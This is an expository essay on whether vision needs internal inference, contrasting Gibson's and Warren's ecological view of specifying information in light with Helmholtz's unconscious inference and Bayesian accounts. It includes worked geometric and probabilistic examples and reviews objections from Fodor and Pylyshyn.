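# Ecological Perception: Is Visual Information Sufficient for Recognition Without Internal Inference?

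## The ambiguity of images and the theory that vision infers

Ecological perception is an approach to the study of the senses that the American psychologist James J. Gibson (1904–1979) developed from the 1940s onwards. Gibson held that the light around an animal in its normal surroundings has enough structure for the animal to see what matters to it without relying on stored knowledge. Most vision scientists have thought instead that the light entering an eye at any moment fits a great many scenes equally well, so the visual system has to infer which scene is most likely. To do that, it needs prior knowledge or assumptions about the world.

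The disagreement covers every kind of seeing, from judging the distance of a wall to recognition, which means telling what kind of thing, or which individual, one is looking at. It has been bad-tempered at times. *Optic Flow*, Rogers's (2021) review of Gibson's legacy, quotes the psychologist Stuart Sutherland's verdict that Gibson "handicapped a generation of workers". The case against Gibson starts from the fact that images are ambiguous.

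### From scene to image and back

The eye's optics focus light from a three-dimensional scene into a two-dimensional image on the retina, the sheet of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye. Anyone who knows where the surfaces and light sources are, and how the surfaces reflect light, can compute the image that an eye at a given position will receive. Vision scientists call this the forward problem. Seeing seems to require solving the inverse problem, which is to work out the scene from the image.

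Working out a scene from its image is harder than working out the image from the scene, because different scenes can produce the same image. Suppose a post 1 m tall stands 10 m away, with its middle at eye level. Its visual angle, the angle at the eye between the lines to its top and bottom, is 2 × arctan(0.5/10), or about 5.7 degrees. A post 2 m tall at 20 m has the same visual angle, as does a toy post 10 cm tall at 1 m. In general, a post of height h at distance d has the visual angle θ = 2 arctan(h/(2d)). The image gives θ but leaves both h and d unknown, so it determines only the ratio of height to distance.

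In *Vision*, Frances Egan recounts a related point that the philosopher George Berkeley made in 1709. Distance is a line pointing end-on at the eye, so every point along it lands on the same spot of the retina, and no retinal pattern corresponds to a particular distance, such as ten feet.

Depth is the most obvious property that an image leaves ambiguous, but lightness and colour are ambiguous too. The light that reaches the eye from a matt surface depends on the light falling on the surface multiplied by the fraction that the surface reflects. A white sheet that reflects 80 per cent of 100 units of light sends back 80 units, and so does a dark grey card that reflects 20 per cent of 400. Colour is ambiguous because the eye has only a few kinds of colour-sensitive cell, so different mixtures of light can look the same. The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz pointed out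 in his 1878 lecture *The Facts of Perception* that red light mixed with green-blue looks the same white as yellow mixed with ultramarine, as do many other mixtures.

In *Information Is Where You Find It*, the psychologist William Warren (2021) sets out this argument in order to attack it. He gives a longer list of what is lost when a scene becomes an image: depth, size, shape, hidden surfaces, illumination, reflectance, material, rigidity and mass. Foam-rubber rocks, for example, can look just like real ones. Painters use the same ambiguity, since a flat picture can give the eye exactly the same image as the real view. Rogers's example is René Magritte's *The Human Condition*, in which a painted canvas blends into the landscape behind it. Researchers call scenes that produce the same image equivalent configurations, and there are infinitely many for any one image.

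### Well-posed and ill-posed problems

Mathematicians call problems like this ill-posed. In the early twentieth century, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard defined a well-posed problem as one that has a solution, has only one, and whose solution depends continuously on the data, so that a small enough error in the data changes the solution only slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

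Existence is little problem for vision, since some scene did produce the image. Uniqueness fails, as the posts show. Stability can also fail, though textbook statements of the argument often leave it out. Suppose a visual system looks for the edges of objects by measuring how steeply brightness changes across the image, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. Add a very fine ripple to the image, 0.001 × sin(10,000x), where x is position. The ripple changes the brightness by at most 0.001, which would be negligible if only brightness mattered. But it changes the slope by as much as 10, because the ripple's maximum slope is its height times its frequency. A finer ripple could change the brightness even less and the slope even more. Receptors are noisy, so a system that computed slopes naively would find edges everywhere.

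The usual remedy for an ill-posed problem is to restrict the solutions considered. Someone who knows that every post in the district is 1 m tall can work out a post's distance from its visual angle, so the problem has one answer again. For the ripple, considering only brightness patterns that vary smoothly helps in a similar way.

A problem is therefore ill-posed only relative to a set of data and a set of candidate solutions. The standard argument about vision takes one image as the data and every geometrically possible scene as a candidate. Given those choices, something from outside the image must narrow the candidates. It is a further claim that this something is knowledge held inside the perceiver. The theory of unconscious inference accepts both the choices and the further claim, and Warren's argument that the information is sufficient challenges them.

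### Unconscious inference

According to the entry on unconscious inference in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the scholar Ibn al-Haytham had this idea more than 800 years before Helmholtz (1821–1894), who usually gets the credit. Later psychologists took up Helmholtz's version.

Helmholtz began with the nerves of the eye, which carry an excitation caused by the object rather than a copy of it. Sensations are therefore signs of things and need not resemble them, just as a written name need not resemble its bearer. To see an object, the mind has to work back from the effect to its cause. In a passage of the *Handbook of Physiological Optics* translated in Patton's (2018) *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, Helmholtz called the mental operations that do this unconscious and added that "in their results, they are similar to an inference".

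On this theory, perception works like a syllogism. The major premise is a general rule learned from past experience, the minor premise is the present sensation, and the conclusion is that an object of a certain kind is there. Patton works through a case based on Helmholtz's example of cast shadows. A city-dweller has learned from long experience that a long, oblong shadow on the pavement at dusk generally comes from a tall building (major premise). Such a shadow now lies on the pavement (minor premise). So the city-dweller sees the shadow as a building's, and may even see a moving bump on its edge as a window opening. In an unfamiliar town, this conclusion can be wrong. If there is a river across the way, the shadow may be a ship's and the bump a sail's, and once the city-dweller realises this, the whole appearance changes.

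People do not go through these steps consciously. Helmholtz explained in the 1878 lecture that the major premise need never be expressed as a sentence, because it is what remains of many separate impressions that have long been forgotten. He took language as his model. Adults understand the words of their native language immediately and without effort, even though the connection between words and meanings is arbitrary, but they cannot say when or from what examples they learned those meanings. By then Helmholtz had stopped using the phrase "unconscious inference", to avoid confusion with what Schopenhauer's followers meant by it, though his idea had not changed.

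The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes an earlier text that illustrates this with touch. If you put two fingers on a table, apart, with a grain of sand under each, you feel two grains. If you press the two fingers together with one grain between them, the same two nerves may respond in the same way, yet you feel one grain. Helmholtz thought the difference must come from an awareness of where the fingers are.

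Helmholtz thought the rules of inference were learned, while the physiologist Ewald Hering held that much of our spatial vision is inborn. They disagreed about where the visual system gets its organisation, and either view is compatible with inference. Helmholtz, who founded the inferential tradition, also cared about movement almost as much as Gibson did. In the lecture, he treats every movement that changes how things look as a kind of experiment that tests whether the perceiver has understood how the objects lie in space.

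In the twentieth century, the British psychologist Richard Gregory developed the syllogism into a theory that perceptions are hypotheses. Rogers quotes the opening of *Eye and Brain* (1966), where Gregory writes that the eyes receive "tiny distorted upside-down images" and that it is close to miraculous that we see solid objects. In *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, Gregory (1997) likened perceptions to the predictive hypotheses of science, because the visual system, like a scientist, goes beyond its data, and a perception is its current best theory. On this view, an illusion is a wrong hypothesis, and it can reveal the knowledge used to form it.

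Irvin Rock, an American psychologist of perception, went further in the same direction in *The Logic of Perception* (1983). Egan describes Rock as treating much of perception as making and testing hypotheses. This school often discusses size constancy, the fact that a person walking away does not seem to shrink, although the person's image on the retina does. The inferential explanation is that the visual system takes distance into account. From a visual angle of 5.7 degrees, it infers that an object is 2 m tall if there are signs that the object is 20 m away, but 1 m tall if the signs indicate 10 m. Rock thought perception was intelligent in this sense, but insisted that it works independently of what the person consciously knows.

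The theory would be easy to refute if it claimed that vision uses everything a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry therefore treats vision as having an intelligence separate from ordinary thinking, one that reaches its conclusions within a tenth to a third of a second. The entry's best example is a picture of a horse with a rectangle across its middle, in which the visible front and rear are much too far apart for any real horse. Viewers see one absurdly long horse because the contours line up on either side of the rectangle, and vision treats aligned contours as belonging together despite what viewers know about horses.

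A process counts as inference in the literal sense only if the perceiver represents premises internally and derives a conclusion about the scene from them. No one thinks a thermostat reasons about the room when a bending metal strip switches off the heating. Gary Hatfield's survey *Perception as Unconscious Inference* (2002) finds that most theorists in this tradition have meant inference literally, not as an analogy. The literal claim is more interesting, but its defenders have to explain where the premises are and how the visual system got them.

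### Bayes' rule

Helmholtz's syllogism yields a flat conclusion. Perception deals in likelier and less likely scenes, and since the later twentieth century researchers have usually put the theory in terms of probability. The tool is Bayes' rule. For a scene S and an image I,

P(S | I) = P(I | S) × P(S) / P(I)

P(S) is the prior, the probability of the scene before taking the image into account. P(I | S) is the likelihood, the probability that such a scene would produce this image. Their product, divided by the overall probability of the image, is the posterior P(S | I), the probability of the scene given the image. The likelihood belongs to the forward problem of predicting an image from a scene, which is easy in optics. Bayes' rule uses it to address the harder inverse problem of inferring the scene from the image.

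In an invented example, an image contains an ellipse that only two scenes could have produced: a circular disc slanted away from the viewer, or a flat ellipse facing the viewer squarely. Discs such as plates and coins are common, so the slanted disc has a prior of 0.8 and the flat ellipse 0.2. But a disc can lie at any slant, and few slants yield an ellipse of this shape, so the disc has a likelihood of 0.1, against 0.3 for the flat ellipse. The posterior probability of each scene is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products for both scenes.

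| Scene | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted disc | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Upright ellipse | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Slanted disc, equal priors | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Upright ellipse, equal priors | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

With the first set of priors, the disc is more probable than the ellipse, at 0.08/0.14, or about 0.57. With equal priors, its probability drops to 0.25 and the ellipse is more probable. The image is the same in both cases, and only the assumption about how common discs are has changed. The disc is more probable only when its prior is above 0.75. This example illustrates the received view that the data underdetermine the scene, so vision also relies on prior knowledge to interpret it.

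The same arithmetic shows when priors stop mattering. Suppose the viewer leans to one side, and the outline changes in a way that an upright ellipse would almost never produce. The ellipse's likelihood falls from 0.3 to 0.001, while the disc's stays at 0.1. The disc's posterior is now 0.998 with the original priors and 0.990 with equal ones. Strong enough data outweigh the prior unless the prior is extreme. No formula can determine how often natural vision has data this strong.

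Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner would weigh two possible scenes, not what happens in a brain, and someone or something has to propose the scenes first. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry stresses that Bayesian inference only ranks hypotheses, whereas the main work of unconscious inference is to generate them, including odd ones like the long horse.

Computer vision faces the same ambiguity, and most of it now relies on artificial neural networks. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Training gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections over many examples until the network's output scores well on a chosen measure. These networks matter to the dispute because a trained network can label a photograph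 even though no one has written a rule or a prior into it. The encyclopedia entry treats this as compatible with the theory that vision infers. It describes the visual system as a neural network too, and uses "inference" to name the stages at which a network reaches a decision about ambiguous input. A Gibsonian would say that this definition abandons the claim that vision literally infers.

### Gibson, Warren and the light around an observer

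Gibson came to the problem through work on aviation. Hochberg, a colleague who argued with Gibson at Cornell University for fifteen years, writes in the memoir *James Jerome Gibson* that Gibson joined the US Army Air Force in 1942 and ran a unit that used motion pictures to test would-be pilots. A pilot coming in to land has to see where the aircraft is heading and how the ground lies, and experiments with spots of light in dark rooms helped little with explaining how. Gibson went on to publish three books, in 1950, 1966 and 1979, each more radical than the one before. The first still treated the retinal image as the basic stimulus, though not as a static picture. Within a decade, Gibson had replaced the retinal image with the optic array, according to Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018) in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*.

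The optic array is the pattern of light converging from all directions on a point where an eye could be. It exists whether or not an eye is there. When the point of observation moves, the array changes in a lawful way called optic flow. Nearby things sweep past faster than distant ones, and when someone moves straight ahead, the whole pattern streams outwards from the spot they are heading for. Gibson thought that the useful properties of the array were often relations of this sort, such as ratios and rates of change, and that a perceiver detects them without inference, a process called pickup. Ultimately, the perceiver picks up affordances, Gibson's term for what a thing allows a particular animal to do. For example, a gap between two parked cars affords passage to a child but perhaps not to the child's father.

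Warren, one of the most prominent of Gibson's followers, argues that problems that are logically ill-posed may be "ecologically well-posed", meaning that they have a definite solution once the regularities of an animal's surroundings are taken into account. By contrast, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry argues that visual input is rarely enough to determine a single interpretation, and that a theory without inference has trouble explaining pictures that flip between two appearances while the light stays the same.

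### Three questions

Egan thinks the dispute is not about whether the light contains a lot of information, as Gibson's side holds, or little, as Helmholtz's side holds. Someone who believes that vision involves inference can grant that the light is as rich as Gibson claimed and still ask what the visual system does with it. Three questions need separate answers, and the two posts can help distinguish them.

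*Is the information available?* This question concerns light and surroundings, and geometry can answer it without reference to a perceiver. Rogers regards the optic array as the right starting point because it does not depend on any particular eye. From a fixed point, the near post and the far post have the same visual angle. If the point moves 10 cm sideways, the direction of the post at 10 m changes by about 0.57 degrees and that of the post at 20 m by about 0.29. The ratio of the two shifts gives the ratio of the distances, provided that the posts stand still. Calculating the absolute distances also requires the size of the movement.

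A difference of a quarter of a degree may be present in the light without perceivers using it. Only experiments can show whether people or animals respond to it, and a good experiment varies that difference while holding constant everything else that might guide the response.

*Do people use this information without inference?* Suppose people sway from side to side and then see which of two posts is nearer. Helmholtz described how things by the wayside seem to glide past a walker, the distant ones more slowly, and wrote that from their apparent speed "safe conclusions can be drawn" about how far away they are. On that account, the distance people see is a conclusion from two premises, the shift and the assumption that posts do not move. For Gibson, the nervous system responds to the pattern of shifts itself. The posts do stay still, but no one has to represent that fact. Both accounts predict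 that a person can walk up to the nearer post, so this behavior does not distinguish between them.

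## Warren's argument that the information is sufficient

Warren infers what information is available from animals' successful behavior. Animals move through woods and avoid collisions, so something must put them in contact with their surroundings, and Warren doesn't think it is prior knowledge. The argument has seven steps.

1. On the received view, an image fits many scenes, so a visual system needs prior knowledge of the world to settle on one.
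2. The system must have got this knowledge somehow. If it did so by perceiving, then perception is possible without the knowledge. If it did so in another way, the theory owes an account of that way.
3. The received view gives no such account, so it explains knowledge of the world by assuming knowledge of the world.
4. Vision evolved to guide behaviour. An animal has to detect the properties that matter to what it does, and need not reconstruct the physical scene.
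5. Animals do detect many of these properties reliably.
6. If prior knowledge cannot be the starting point, reliable detection is possible only where patterns of stimulation specify the properties.
7. So there is specifying information for whatever animals perceive successfully, and scientists should look for it.

Warren leaves step 6 largely unstated, and most of the argument's problems come from that step. The charge of circularity needs an answer first, because without one, recognition may still require prior knowledge.

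### Is the received view circular?

Gibson objected in 1979 that a theory cannot explain how animals come to know their surroundings if it assumes they already have that knowledge. Warren builds on this objection, arguing that if the input to vision were as ambiguous as textbooks claim, animals would need to know about their surroundings before they could see them, and even before vision could evolve.

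Shaw, Turvey and Mace (1982), in *Ecological Psychology*, had already rejected the reply that evolution supplied the knowledge. They argued that at any point in a species' history, there must have been an ancestor whose reasoning already fitted its environment, or it would have left no offspring. Evolution can pass on this fit, but in their view it cannot explain how the fit arose. The theory would therefore need a source of knowledge outside evolution.

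Natural selection does not seem to need an ancestor that already had the right knowledge. In the earlier example, the elliptical outline came from a slanted disc 57 per cent of the time and from an upright ellipse 43 per cent of the time. Suppose an animal eats only when it responds correctly to the shape that is there. Animals born with a tendency to treat such outlines as discs will eat 57 times in 100, and animals born with the opposite tendency will eat 43 times. Over the generations the disc tendency spreads because animals with it go hungry less often, even though no ancestor knew how common discs were or could tell the two shapes apart by looking.

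Learning within a lifetime can do something similar. In that example, discs produced the outline with probability 0.1 and upright ellipses with probability 0.3. A learner who knows these two figures, and who meets the outline in 14 per cent of encounters, can solve 0.1p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.14 for the proportion p of discs, which is 0.8. The learner can therefore work out the prior even though each outline is ambiguous. Warren could fairly answer that the two figures are also knowledge, about how shapes form images, and that inferential theories need this knowledge as well as priors. But the learner could acquire it through touch, or natural selection could build it in.

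Warren's own account also relies on history. It holds that visual systems adapt to the available information through evolution, development and learning, which tune their neural networks to it. A process that can tune a network to patterns that gravity makes reliable can presumably also bias it towards scenes in which things rest on the ground. (Whether such a bias amounts to knowledge is a separate dispute, which depends on Warren's distinction between constraints in the environment and priors in the head.) The charge of circularity therefore works only against theorists who assume prior knowledge without saying where it comes from.

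Warren is right that vision could never have started if light were hopelessly ambiguous, because selection and learning both require stimulation to be related to something that matters. But a split of 57 to 43, which is far short of specification, is enough for vision to start.

### What vision is for

Warren's claim about the purpose of vision mainly challenges David Marr, the British neuroscientist whose book *Vision* was published posthumously in 1982. Marr defined seeing as finding out what is where by looking. In *Computational Evolutionary Perception*, Hoffman and Singh quote his view that human vision constructs "a true description of what is there".

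In *Does This Computational Theory Solve the Right Problem?* (2012), Warren praised Marr for asking what vision is for before asking how it works, as Gibson had done, but thought Marr had picked the wrong goal. Marr wanted vision to produce a general-purpose description of the world in Euclidean terms, with true lengths and angles. Images do not determine such a description, so Marr had to add assumptions. Warren argued that these assumptions did not match the real regularities of nature and that the resulting solutions were fragile. People also do not seem to recover Euclidean shape. They are good at seeing the qualitative form of a surface, its hills, dales and ridges, but much worse at seeing its exact depths.

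A turning object shows why exact depth is harder to recover. Suppose the object is far enough away for perspective to be negligible, and turns about a vertical axis at ω radians per second. A point at depth z in front of the axis crosses the view at speed ωz. The speeds of several points give the ratios of their depths, but an object half as deep turning twice as fast would produce the same speeds. To tell the two objects apart, an observer needs the acceleration, which has magnitude ω²x for a point at sideways distance x from the axis. If ω is 0.1 and x and z are both 10 cm, the point moves at 1 cm per second, and its speed changes by only 1 per cent in a tenth of a second. Hogervorst, Kappers and Koenderink (1996) concluded from an analysis of shape from motion that recovering metric structure (true proportions) requires far more sensitive measurements than recovering affine structure,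 which leaves open how much the shape is stretched or sheared in depth.

Some computational theorists have also given up on reconstruction. Edelman (2012), in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, accepts that vision is ill-posed if its goal is to recover the geometry and reflectance of surfaces, but doubts that this goal is worth pursuing. A complete list of every surface's position, orientation and reflectance would still need to be interpreted, just like the array of brightness values that textbooks begin with. A catalogue of labelled objects would not be enough either, because it would not help someone who wants "something to swat a fly with". Like Gibson, Edelman thinks an animal needs affordances from its visual system. But Edelman wants the visual system to compute them by comparing the present scene with what the animal has seen before, and complains that Gibson never appreciated the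 computation involved. Someone can therefore agree with Warren about what vision is for and still think that vision depends on stored experience.

*A computational and evolutionary perspective on the role of representation* (1994) defends scene recovery as a promising model of general-purpose vision against critics who wanted to build vision around particular tasks. A system built around a few tasks may be unable to handle a new one. *A moving observer in a three-dimensional world* adds that animals fetch objects that are out of view, so their memory must represent something about where things are, even if nobody yet knows in what form. Warren can accept both points, since he only needs the claim, which seems right, that vision can succeed at many tasks without a complete and accurate model of the scene.

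### The Information Hypothesis

The whole scene cannot be recovered from the stimulation, but this matters less if vision does not have to recover it. The stimulation then has to determine only the particular properties an animal needs. The central claim, which Warren calls the Information Hypothesis, is that whenever an animal can perceive a property of its environment, a higher-order variable in the stimulation specifies that property. The property may be subtle and the variable complicated.

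Warren allows that many properties may have no specifying variable. Light need not specify the voltage in an overhead cable, for example, and this does not count against the hypothesis, because nobody sees voltage. Warren also does not claim that animals perceive everything accurately, or that they perceive the quantities physicists measure.

Specification, for Warren, is a one-to-one or many-to-one relation between patterns and values of a property. Several different patterns can go with the same value, but no pattern can go with two values. In symbols, let f(S) be the pattern that a scene S produces, p(S) the value of the property in that scene, and N the set of scenes that occur in the animal's niche. The pattern specifies the property within N if, for any two scenes in N,

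f(S₁) = f(S₂) implies p(S₁) = p(S₂).

The scenes S₁ and S₂ can differ in every other way. Recovering the whole scene would require f to give a different pattern for every scene, which is a much stronger condition.

Whether the information is sufficient depends largely on the set N, as it did in the district where all the posts were the same height. Contact with the ground is a less artificial example. An object floating on a line of sight that slopes down at 9.1 degrees could be at any distance. But if that line meets the foot of an object standing on level ground, and the eye is 1.6 m above that ground, the foot is 1.6/tan 9.1°, or about 10 m, away. Gravity keeps most things on the ground, so the angle is informative about distance. Warren follows the Swedish psychologist Sverker Runeson in calling such facts of nature "grantors" of information. Another grantor is the tendency of physical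 processes to give surfaces a regular texture, which makes the gradual change of texture across an image informative about slant.

Media other than light also carry information. De Carvalho and Rolla (2020), in *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty*, repeat an older example about sharks, which find prey by the weak electric field that living bodies give off and that varies in rhythm with their breathing. In the shark's niche, such a field indicates something edible. An experimenter with a battery and two electrodes could presumably produce the same field with nothing edible there, but such artificial fields are rare on the sea floor.

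Warren calls patterns like these Gibson information if, within the lawful constraints of a niche, they are specific to properties relevant to behaviour. Where such patterns exist, the problem is ecologically well-posed. *A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking* offers a mathematical proof that this holds for the perception of separate, lasting objects, provided that the data are the whole field of optic arrays at different points rather than one image. However, Warren's definition ensures only that the answer is unique, while Hadamard also required it to be stable. For example, the acceleration of a turning object may specify its depth but be too slight for an eye to measure.

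### Can the hypothesis fail?

The claim that every perceivable property has some variable that specifies it is hard to refute, because nobody can test every variable. When researchers can't find the information for something that people plainly see, Warren advises them to be cleverer and more persistent. When people turn out to be bad at seeing something, it is classed as not perceivable, so the hypothesis doesn't apply to it. In a footnote to the manuscript, Warren explains that the wording is not exactly Gibson's and that "perceivable" was added. Without that word, the hypothesis would be bold but almost certainly false.

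Shaw and colleagues openly adopted "necessary specificity" as an assumption that anyone who believes animals are in contact with reality has to make. They then proposed to look for descriptions of the light that would support it. They also used "perception" to mean an achievement, which excludes dreams and hallucinations, and denied that perception could be true or false, so a mistake can hardly be a counterexample.

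A simple argument underlies the hypothesis. Suppose that a perceiver's response depends only on the stimulation received so far and on an internal make-up that stays the same from scene to scene. If two scenes in the niche gave the same stimulation but differed in some property, the perceiver would respond identically to both and be wrong about one of them. So a perceiver who is always right about the property throughout the niche must be receiving information that specifies it.

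That shows that step 6 holds for perfect perceivers, but it gives Warren little help against Helmholtz, because the proof does not depend on how the perceiver gets from stimulation to response. It applies equally to a perceiver who uses Bayes' rule with a fixed set of priors and to one who picks up information directly. It also does not cover a perceiver who is right 95 times in 100, as animals usually are.

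Proposals about particular variables are easier to test than the general hypothesis. A researcher can change a variable while leaving the property it is meant to specify alone, and see whether the animal's behaviour follows the variable. Warren's case studies of fish, bees and people largely take this form. A negative result would rule out that variable. Many negative results would not refute the general hypothesis, but they would be a good reason to stop looking for such variables.

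The rival theory has the same weakness, since a modeller who can choose the prior after seeing the data can fit almost any judgement. Neither side therefore gains much from accusing the other of being unfalsifiable. *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, a recent attack on the idea that brains carry out Bayesian inference, calls a framework that can account for any outcome "a metaphysical comfort blanket". It proposes that Bayesians say in advance which neurons carry the prior, which carry the prediction errors, and exactly how each group will respond.

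### How reliable must a pattern be?

Warren says that information is specific, whereas cues are probabilistic. But in the same paper, Warren grants that one could describe specificity in Bayesian terms as a posterior probability close to 1. That description still makes specificity probabilistic, and ecological psychologists disagree about whether this matters.

Rob Withagen and Anthony Chemero argued from evolution in *Naturalizing Perception* (2009) that it should not. Natural selection produces variation, and it produces traits that are only good enough. Members of one species should therefore differ in which variables they use, and many should rely on variables that do not specify anything. They thought perception could still be direct if directness comes in degrees. Their argument is a difficulty for Warren because the same process that tunes visual systems without prior knowledge would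 leave some of them relying on imperfect variables.

As evidence that specificity matters, Warren cites a student project from years earlier, in which Michael Kalish trained a small neural network to catch a ball while varying the correlation between the network's visual input and the place where the ball arrived. The network needed fewer rounds of training once the correlation rose above 0.90, and far fewer above 0.95. Warren concludes that a simple network can quickly converge on a variable that is specific to something relevant. The project is known only from Warren's short report, which gives no details of the network, the number of runs or the size of the drop in training.

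Even taken at face value, the result fits the opposing view at least as well as Warren's. Suppose the landing points have a standard deviation of 1 m. The best linear prediction from an input that correlates with them at 0.90 has a typical error of √(1 − 0.90²), or 44 cm, and at 0.95 the error is still 31 cm. So training was already much quicker with inputs that left real uncertainty about where the ball would land. The network did learn to catch without being given a prior, which favours Warren, although an opponent will say that training built a prior into its connections.

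De Carvalho and Rolla describe an experiment with people that supports the same conclusion. David Jacobs and colleagues showed observers simulated collisions between two balls and asked which was heavier, and by how much. The motions specify the answer because momentum is conserved, which makes the ratio of the balls' masses the inverse of the ratio of their velocity changes. If one ball's velocity changes by 1 m per second and the other's by 3, the first is three times as heavy. Other variables, such as the difference between the balls' speeds after the collision, match the mass ratio only in some sets of collisions.

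The observers judged 64 collisions without feedback, then two blocks of 74 with feedback, then 64 more without. In one version, all the variables correlated highly with the mass ratio, and observers who started with a non-specifying variable kept using it. In another, only the specifying variable correlated highly, so the others led to poor judgments. Observers in that version tended to switch to the specifying variable, and those who found it improved dramatically. The result does not contradict the Information Hypothesis, since a specifying variable was available in both versions. But it breaks the link between success and specification that Warren's argument relies on, because people who judged well were not always using the variable that specified the mass ratio.

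De Carvalho and Rolla draw a more conservative conclusion. They say that smoke only makes fire likely in the world at large, but that in a particular environment smoke may occur only with fire, and there it specifies fire. They think that all information is specifying, but that some of it specifies only locally. However, almost any correlation becomes perfect if the environment is defined narrowly enough. For example, the niche could be a single kitchen where the fridge has never run out of beer. To test the claim fairly, a researcher would have to set the limits of the niche before finding out where the perceiver succeeds.

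Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld (2018), in *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for 'higher' cognition*, would drop the requirement that a pattern in the light go with exactly one state of the environment. They call information that meets this requirement lawful, and distinguish it from general information, which is any regularity that makes one thing likely given another. In their example, an unopened beer can usually contains beer. Similarly, a colleague's thermos usually contains coffee, except on days when the colleague is ill. People rely on such regularities, and Bruineberg and colleagues think information has to include them if affordances are to cover social life, as Gibson said they should.

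Bruineberg and colleagues discuss an objection from Withagen and John van der Kamp. A fridge is a reliable sign of both beer and milk. If the light from the fridge carries information about both, that information cannot explain why someone sees a chance of beer and not of milk. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that skilled people are selectively open to what is relevant to them at the time. This describes what happens, but it makes the selection depend on something about the person, which is an inferential theorist's starting point.

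*General Ecological Information Does Not Support the Perception of Anything* (2018), a reply from the stricter side, raises a different problem. The regularity connects two things in the world, cans and beer, but it does not connect beer with light. The can's surface structures the reflected light whatever is inside, so the light can specify the can but not its contents. The reply draws on the psychologist Sabrina Golonka's distinction between law-based and conventional uses of information. A thirsty person uses the light in a law-based way to guide a hand to the can and uses the same light in a conventional way to choose that can over a cola, but the convention cannot guide the hand.

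This keeps specification strict, but a great deal of recognition looks like the conventional case, because what makes something a thing of its kind often does not show on its surface. A visitor from a country without letter boxes can see a red pillar with a slot wide enough for an envelope, but nothing in the light at that moment specifies the postal service that would deliver a letter put into it. *Higher order affordances* takes the boldest position, that all affordances lawfully structure the energy around an animal, including those that psychologists usually explain by remembering or imagining. The postal service would then be specified only by patterns that stretch over months and across many places. To detect such a pattern, a person has to carry something over from one occasion to the next, and a theory that does without stored knowledge has to explain what that is.

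## Arguments over whether pickup is inference under another name

Even when a pattern in the light specifies something about the scene, an animal still has to get from the pattern to perceiving what it specifies. Gibson called this step pickup and held that it involves no inference. The best-known attack on that claim is *How direct is visual perception?* (1981), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. They defended the usual inferential theory, which they called the Establishment view, and thought that "pickup" was either an empty word or another name for inference.

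### Shoes and Leonardos

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's first complaint is that pickup makes recognition too easy to explain. People's ability to see that something is a shoe could be explained by saying that they pick up the property of being a shoe, which all shoes and only shoes have. The art historian Bernard Berenson, who was famous for telling at a glance whether a painting was a genuine Leonardo, could be said to have picked up the property of having been painted by Leonardo. These explanations aren't false, but they don't explain how anyone recognises a shoe or a Leonardo. The linguist Noam Chomsky had made the same complaint in 1959 about the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who held that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky remarked that such properties are "free for the asking", since one can be named to account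 for any response.

Gibson therefore needs a rule about which properties an animal can pick up, and Fodor and Pylyshyn consider several he could use. One is that animals pick up only ecological properties. But Gibson seems to choose these by asking what animals like us can perceive, which is circular. Another is that animals pick up only what their perceptual systems respond to. Gibson counts the eyes, the head that turns them and the body that moves the head as parts of the visual system, but not the brain. If the brain is included, anything a person can tell by looking counts as pickup, including that something is a shoe or a painting by Leonardo.

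A more promising rule allows only properties that appear in scientific laws. Philosophers call such properties projectible, because we can project what holds of examined cases to new ones. Being gold is projectible, but being my grandmother's favourite metal isn't, even if her favourite is gold, because the laws about gold would stay the same if her taste changed. There are laws about how a surface's texture structures light, so the rule allows texture. There don't seem to be laws about how edible things or writing implements structure light, so the rule would exclude affordances, which Gibson particularly wanted to include.

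This objection only partly applies to Warren's version of the theory, which requires the information to be a pattern of stimulation and so rules out "being a shoe". If a researcher can write down a variable and measure it in the light without asking anyone what they see, then pickup of that variable is a hypothesis that could be wrong. Researchers have proposed many such variables for steering and for judging distance, but a variable for shoes is much harder to imagine. The charge of emptiness is therefore more serious for recognition than for getting around.

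Mistakes cause a related difficulty. If directly perceiving that something is edible means that it really is edible, then a person who mistakes a poisonous toadstool for an edible mushroom isn't directly perceiving edibility, and the theory needs a separate explanation of the mistake. Fodor and Pylyshyn find it inconceivable that perception and misperception use different kinds of mechanism. Gibsonians often answer that the perceiver failed to pick up all the information, as when a bird flies into a window. But a person may see the window in the same light, and the inferential explanation is that people know more about windows. A Gibsonian could reply that people have learned to pick up something the bird ignores, such as the way reflections slide across the glass. An experimenter could test this reply by removing the reflections.

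### What illusions are good for

Fodor and Pylyshyn think there is a principled limit on what an animal can pick up. When two things always go together, such as a layout of surfaces and the light it reflects, each carries information about the other. That correlation alone does not explain why the light specifies the layout to an observer, rather than the reverse. Separating the two shows which one vision detects. People see an object when a hologram supplies the light without the object, but they see nothing when the lamp is switched off and the object is still there. What they see depends on the light, so the light is what vision detects.

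On this account, an illusion occurs when the specifying pattern is present without the thing it normally specifies. If a pattern specifies a property to an observer, then reproducing the pattern alone should make the observer see the property. Gibson disapproved of theories built on laboratory illusions because those illusions depend on situations that don't occur in nature. Yet, as Fodor and Pylyshyn point out, he relied on experiments in which simulated optic flow made people see motion that wasn't there.

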